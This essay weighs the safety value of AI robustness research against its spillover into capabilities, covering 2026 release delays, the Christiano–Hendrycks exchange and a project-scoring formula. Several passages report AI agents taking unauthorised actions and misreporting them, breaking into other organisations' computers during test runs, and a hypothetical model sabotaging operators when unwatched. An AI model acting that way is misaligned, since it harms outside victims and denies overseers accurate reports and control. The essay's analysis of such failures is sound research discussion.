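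The press accounts describe these failures as occasional but don't give rates, so some may not have been tail failures. Astra's average ability did not stop the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

Fixing these faults would have commercial spillover because it would let OpenAI sell the model. The technical effect could be positive or negative. An agent that reports its actions accurately is easier to correct, but training it to stay within its instructions could make it give up sooner and complete fewer difficult tasks.

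In November 2026, Anthropic went further and put off the general release of some of its most advanced models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays".

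Better misuse filters would again have commercial benefits, since Anthropic needs them before it can sell these models widely. The effort may slow its capabilities research for a while, because Anthropic moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and planned to move well over 100 in all.

It is less clear that the market rewards such decisions. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but many things can move a share price in a day. Amodei has said that filters for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes him saying they "cut into our margins" but are the right thing to use. If the filters do reduce margins, Anthropic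 is paying for more safety than its customers demand.

Amodei thinks companies can put pressure on each other in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says rivals then become much more interested in those practices, though this is his own account of a strategy he favours. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

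### What the market leaves out

A simple formula shows why companies fix some rare failures and neglect others. Suppose a failure has probability $p$. It would cost the company $C$ in lost business and do harm $H$ to other people, and the company expects to pay for a share $\lambda$ of that harm. A company that cared only about profit would spend up to

$$p\,(C+\lambda H)$$

to prevent it. When a robotaxi passes a school bus, the bus may have a camera, the school district can complain, and the regulator knows whom to call. Both $C$ and $\lambda$ are high. For other failures they can be close to zero.

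Harm to outsiders is one such case. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI system got into the AI company Hugging Face using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw. Claude broke into three organisations, which Anthropic discovered when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. The victims had not chosen to take part. Claude's rate was about one organisation per 47,000 runs, which few developers would notice in an average.

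The same incidents show how easily failures can go unseen, and a company can't learn from a failure it never finds. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its system was responsible. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In another case, researchers found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website but could not say with confidence whose agents they were. Victims can't sue when nobody can identify the attacker.

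Some failures are too rare to learn from by waiting for them to happen. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in $n$ trials, a tester needs about $3n$ trials without a failure. US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and checking this would take about three billion flight hours without one. A chatbot that gets a billion requests a day reaches three billion in three days, but only after its release, and those requests are useful as a test only if someone can recognise the failure among the answers.

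Other failures are so severe that the company couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing \$10 trillion in damage. Society should be willing to spend up to \$10 billion a year to remove that risk. Scripps News puts Anthropic's market value at around \$1.3 trillion. Its shareholders can't lose more than that, so removing the risk is worth at most \$1.3 billion a year to them.

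Competition can reduce the incentive further. A company that delays a model bears the whole cost, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from a safer world. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Amodei's later essay argues that making companies liable for the harm they cause is necessary but not enough to ensure safety, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

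### FAR.AI's forecast

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI predicted that companies would have stronger economic reasons to fix AI's weaknesses as they deployed profitable but vulnerable systems. FAR.AI said that few people were losing large sums of money because of such weaknesses at the time.

The direction of the forecast was right. Since then, developers have accepted higher running costs, reassigned staff and held back finished models because of failures that barely affect average scores. They did this partly for customers, but regulators also pushed Waymo, and Anthropic says it acted partly on principle.

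Most of the forecast remains untested. FAR.AI expected spending on robustness to rival all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget, but only after AI had transformed the economy. It gave researchers a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before that point, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it.

FAR.AI hoped that the extra money might eventually produce defences that attackers can't break, as happened in cryptography. The encryption standard that the US introduced in 1975 was broken by 1999, but its 2001 successor is still secure in practice. FAR.AI also expected attackers to gain stronger incentives and better tools as AI spread, so higher spending on defence may not reduce successful attacks.

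## How should spillover count when choosing a robustness problem?

A researcher choosing between robustness problems should weigh spillover against how much each project would improve safety. For most projects, spillover probably does little harm, and the severity of the failure and whether a company would fix it anyway matter more. A few projects could improve models across many tasks, and for those the harm from spillover can outweigh the safety benefit. Spillover may also do more harm now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

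### The exchange between Christiano and Hendrycks

Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks apparently argued about this in early 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong that January. Hendrycks's part is clear because his reply also appears in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, his comment history there. The other writer is almost certainly Christiano, since another participant credits him with early work on human feedback.

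Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing". Christiano partly disagreed. He was most worried about AI systems that try to cause harm, and he argued that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner didn't help. He cared about how safe a system is at a given level of ability. But he agreed that a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful, and gave robustness and RLHF as examples. He thought avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

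Hendrycks answered that most adversarial robustness research doesn't improve general capabilities, and that researchers should explicitly aim to avoid spillover and measure whether they succeed. Christiano replied that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products more valuable.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because Christiano was describing commercial spillover and Hendrycks was mostly concerned with technical spillover. Hendrycks granted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, which could bring dangers sooner, but he considered this a very small effect compared with working on capabilities directly. However, his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, as well as prediction, reasoning and planning. By that standard, training an agent to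 complete its tasks every time is capabilities work, even when a safety researcher does it.

Hendrycks measured general capabilities for images by accuracy on ImageNet, because it predicts performance on so many other tasks. He also said he would change his mind if robustness research became the best way to raise that accuracy. Many capabilities researchers would then start working on it, and safety researchers should move to something else.

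AdvProp came close to meeting this condition in 2019, when it helped set an ImageNet record for models trained without extra data. Capabilities researchers did not move into the field in large numbers, probably because most of the gain disappeared when ordinary training used the same amount of compute. The condition is a sensible reason to leave a field, but it gives little warning because it is met only after somebody has demonstrated spillover.

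Christiano thought the total effect was small in any case. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, he expected them to speed up AI progress by less than 1%. He guessed that the same people would add only about 3% even if they all worked on capabilities, because extra researchers get in each other's way and computing power limits what they can do. If AI would otherwise take ten years to reach some dangerous level, a 1% speedup would bring that date forward by about five weeks. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

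### The formula and its example

Christiano suggested scoring research by its safety progress minus a penalty for speeding up AI:

$$V=S-XK$$

Here $S$ is the amount of safety progress and $K$ is the amount of capability progress, measured so that one unit of each takes a similar amount of labour. $X$ is how many units of safety progress are needed to offset one unit of capability progress.

He compared a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with another that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. The first is better if

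$$10-X>1,\qquad\text{that is, if } X<9$$

If $X$ is between 9 and 10, the first project still does more good than harm, but its net benefit is smaller than the second project's. If $X$ is above 10, the first project does more harm than good. Someone who always picks the project with the least spillover would choose the second whatever the value of $X$, and so behaves as though $X$ were at least 9.

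The example also shows a problem with ranking projects by the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. The second project has an infinite ratio because it makes no capability progress, yet it makes a tenth as much safety progress as the first.

Hendrycks accepted that improving this ratio was the underlying goal, but argued that researchers shouldn't use the ratio to make decisions, because competition and wishful thinking would distort their estimates of it. Similarly, someone who wants to drive safely may do better with a rule against drinking before driving than by judging each evening whether they are sober enough.

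A modest bias can justify such a rule. Suppose $X=1$ and a researcher expects a project to yield 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, for a score of 9. If the researcher has overestimated the safety benefit fivefold and missed two thirds of the spillover, the real score is $2-3=-1$, and the modest project, with a score of 1, would have been better.

It is less clear which way researchers are biased. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that capabilities work brings investors' money, publications and prestige, so people will find arguments for it too easily. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and the academic centre CHAI reported the opposite pressures. In their experience, alignment researchers feel uncomfortable contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and their peers expect them to work on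 safety. The bias probably depends on where someone works, so a researcher at a company that sells AI has more reason to adopt a strict rule than one whose colleagues disapprove of capabilities research.

### How large could X be?

Nobody has measured $X$, but another comment on the Conjecture post gives a way to estimate it. The commenter multiplies three numbers:

- $A$ is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter guesses 1% to 10%.
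- $B$ is how much safety researchers speed up AI if they ignore spillover, compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- $C$ is how bad it is to get capabilities a month earlier, compared with how good it is to get safety research a month earlier. The guess is 10.

The product $ABC$ is the harm from spillover as a share of the benefit from safety research, and it is between 1% and 10% under these guesses.

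The same numbers give a value for $X$. If $N$ people work on AI, one person's monthly output moves capabilities forward by about $1/N$ of a month. The safety field has only $AN$ people, so the same labour moves safety forward by $1/(AN)$ of a month. The harm from a unit of capability progress, divided by the benefit from a unit of safety progress, is therefore

$$X=\frac{C/N}{1/(AN)}=AC$$

With the commenter's guesses, $X$ is between 0.1 and 1, far below 9. Safety work is worth more per unit because so few people do it.

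The commenter thought the real dispute was about $B$. Many people in AI safety seemed to put $B$ near 100%, or at ten times that for good alignment work. The table shows how much the value of $B$ matters when $C=10$.

| Value of $B$ | Harm as a share of benefit, if $A$ = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, if $A$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

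If safety work advances capabilities ten times as much as capabilities work does, it causes at least as much harm as good. The experiments on robustness suggest that $B$ is usually low. Most attempts at reuse improved accuracy by a point or less, or needed so much extra compute that ordinary methods would have done as well.

However, a few projects can account for most of the average spillover. Suppose 99 safety projects each advance capabilities 1% as much as a capabilities project of the same size, and the hundredth advances them ten times as much as that capabilities project. The average spillover is about 11% of a capabilities project's effect, close to the commenter's guess, but the hundredth project causes nine tenths of the total. RLHF may have been a project like that. The average therefore matters less to a researcher than whether a proposed project could have very large spillover.

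Avoiding spillover also has a downside. The commenter guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

### What changes when AI does AI research

Conjecture's post argues that small advances matter more than they seem to because progress compounds. It also warns that if every alignment researcher accepted a little spillover, it would quickly add up. Christiano's figure of under 1% already covers all safety researchers combined, so the second point holds only if the total is higher than he estimates.

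The argument about compounding has a mathematical problem, which several commenters pointed out. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability $M$, so that $dM/dt=f(M)$. A new method that raises capability by a small amount $\delta$ then brings every later milestone forward by

$$\Delta t\approx\frac{\delta}{f(M)}$$

This is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. Compounding doesn't lengthen it, no matter how steeply progress accelerates.

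The same spillover brings later milestones forward by less as research speeds up. AI that does AI research makes $f(M)$ rise faster as $M$ grows. If $f(M)$ is proportional to $M^2$, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last. If the next doubling will take 12 months, a method that raises capability by 10% today brings later milestones forward by about 2.2 months. After two doublings, the same improvement would bring them forward by about half a month.

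But each of those months may be worth much more. A commenter who defended some acceleration thought that safety work close to a catastrophe could be more than ten times as valuable as most of the work done by 2023. He also expected faster early progress to slow later progress, since computing power and investment take time to grow. If AI development speeds up by a year now and slows by half a year later, and later years are worth twice as much, the two effects cancel.

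That defence works only if the most valuable period is still some way off. If AI is already taking over AI research, the months lost to spillover may come from that period, and there is less time left to regain them. If $C$ rose from 10 to 100, $X$ would be between 1 and 10, so it could reach Christiano's threshold of 9.

Automation could also raise $B$. Capabilities researchers have taken between a few months and six years to find uses for robustness methods. AI agents that can read thousands of old papers and test their methods cheaply might find such uses much sooner, and might also find some that people would never have tried.

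AI can also do safety research, which affects the other side of the formula. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing capabilities but disagrees with people who would largely give up on technical safety work. It gives special weight to making automated alignment researchers safe. A robustness project that helped people trust such systems could have a very large $S$, which would justify more spillover than usual.

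### When spillover helps a safety method spread

Some researchers welcome a degree of spillover, because developers adopt safety methods more readily when those methods also improve their products. Christiano made the best case for this in the exchange with Hendrycks. He expected much of the progress on safety to come from people solving problems AI already has, and such solutions nearly always have some commercial value.

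Adoption can matter more than the quality of the method. Suppose a method would yield 10 units of safety if every developer used it. If it makes models worse at ordinary tasks and only 5% of developers adopt it, it yields 0.5 units. A version that makes models slightly better at those tasks might reach 80% of developers and yield 8 units of safety along with 1 unit of capability. The second version is better if $X$, the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of capability, is below 7.5.

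Earlier in the exchange, Hendrycks had argued that OpenAI's alignment team did harm through its work on InstructGPT, which he thought made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and open to anyone, rather than the research behind it. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. He argued that safety advocates should object when a company creates hype, not when research makes products work.

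Developers may also adopt only the part of a method they want, as AdvProp's users do when they discard the settings that resist attack. A weak safeguard can do harm too, by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

The argument from adoption is therefore strongest when a developer can't get the capability gain without the safety gain. When an agent is trained to ignore instructions planted in web pages, for example, that behaviour makes it both safer and more useful. Before starting, a researcher can check whether a developer could keep the part of the method that improves capability and drop the part that improves safety.

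Some people go further and want to speed up particular capabilities on purpose. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes a project to improve how language models reason about questions without checkable answers, such as those in philosophy. The people running it expect this to help safety research more than capabilities research. In its post, Conjecture attacks deliberate acceleration like this, for which it demands overwhelming evidence, more than the incidental spillover of ordinary safety work. The higher standard seems reasonable, because a project that aims to improve reasoning is much more likely than most to be the hundredth project in the earlier example.

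### What each selection rule measures

Researchers could choose a problem by how closely robustness to it tracks capability across models, by whether the work changes the main model, by who already pays for it, or by how severe the harm is. These rules conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different parts of the same calculation. Let $F$ be the share of the work that nobody else would have done. The value of a project is then

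$$V=F\,(S-XK)$$

The correlation with capability is mostly evidence about $F$, although it looks like a measure of $K$. When robustness rises with capability across models, developers will get much of that robustness without help, so a safety researcher adds less by working on it.

Whether the work changes the main model is better evidence about $K$, although this rule fails for detectors of general errors.

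Whether companies already fund the work also affects $F$. If companies would do three quarters of a project anyway, a safety researcher is responsible for only a quarter of both its benefit and its spillover. Commercial demand therefore makes a good project less important, but not harmful.

$S$ depends largely on how severe the harm is, how likely it is, and whether the project would reduce it. The worst-case rule gives only a guess about $K$, so a researcher who uses it alone ignores the rest of the formula.

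Hendrycks has argued that researchers who claim their work helps safety more than capabilities should show this in experiments, because he thinks common sense is unreliable about deep learning. A robustness team can do so fairly easily by testing its models on general tasks with and without the new method. The test won't show how others might later use the method, but it would catch cases such as RoBERTa's gain in numerical reasoning from ANLI. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* likewise tells students to watch for spillover and to advance safety faster than capabilities.

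Leading companies now do much of their robustness work on language models and agents. Examples include Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training against prompt injection. Hendrycks wrote in a later comment that robustness had turned out to be much more tractable for language models than he once thought, while progress on images was extraordinarily slow.

### Three projects compared

The table applies these rules to three possible projects. All three projects involve finding the most damaging inputs, so the worst-case rule predicts low spillover for each and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

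| | Certified defences for image classifiers | Prompt injection defences for agents | Search for inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between robustness and capability | −41.8% for gradient attacks, from a lopsided sample | Weakly positive across 13 models | Unknown |
| Does the work change the model? | Usually | Depends on the defence | No |
| Who already pays? | Few developers | Leading AI companies | Companies, in part |
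| Severity of the harm | Usually limited | Stolen data or money, sometimes worse | Possibly catastrophic |

**Certified defences** come with a proof that no allowed change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. They are attractive because ordinary defences often fail. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. Its inventors found that following the usual direction of attack made the model more accurate. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

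Randomised smoothing can avoid such surprises. If the noise added to the copies of an image has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the answer can't change as long as the total change to the image is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64. Spread evenly over a standard ImageNet photograph, this is less than half a brightness step per pixel value. The guarantee is real, but it covers changes far smaller than a sticker on a road sign.

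Low spillover is therefore a weak reason to choose this project. Developers have little use for a less accurate classifier, and the proof covers few of the failures that could cause a disaster. The project would be worth more if its methods led to guarantees for systems that control dangerous equipment, but someone would have to show how they could.

**Prompt injection defences** protect against a more serious harm. More capable agents seem to resist these attacks only slightly better, so ordinary progress won't solve the problem soon. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on it, which makes $F$ low. An outside researcher can add more by choosing a part that companies neglect, such as independent attacks on their products or harm to people who aren't their customers.

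Spillover also depends on the choice of defence, and can differ between two defences that the worst-case rule treats alike. Requiring a user's approval before an agent sends money adds nothing to the model's abilities. Training the model to keep track of who gave each instruction might make it better at following complicated instructions in general, which Hendrycks would count as a capability.

**A search for catastrophic triggers** looks for rare inputs that make a model do something disastrous, such as sabotaging its operators when it believes nobody is watching. Making a model more capable may not remove such failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that AlphaZero-style game-playing systems are far better than any person but still highly vulnerable to attack. Companies pay for some searches before they release a model, but less than the possible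 harm would justify, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

The search leaves the model unchanged, but a program that finds inputs leading to a chosen bad output could also find prompts that improve the model's mathematics or code. The triggers are dangerous too, because an attacker who learns of one can use it. A researcher could limit both risks by building a search that finds only triggers for harmful behaviour and reporting those triggers privately to the developer.

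The ranking depends on $X$, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the certified defence yields 1 unit of safety and 0.1 units of capability, and 90% of this wouldn't happen otherwise. The prompt injection defence yields 6 units of safety and 1 of capability, of which 20% wouldn't happen otherwise. The search yields 8 units of safety and 1 of capability, of which 70% wouldn't happen otherwise.

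| Project | Value if $X=1$ | Value if $X=5$ | Value if $X=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified defences | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Prompt injection defences | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Search for triggers | 4.90 | 2.10 | −0.70 |

The search is best until $X$ reaches about 7.7, after which the certified defence is slightly better. On these numbers, a researcher who cared only about avoiding spillover would choose the certified defence at every value of $X$. The commenter's guesses imply values between 0.1 and 1, where that researcher would give up more than four fifths of the search's benefit.
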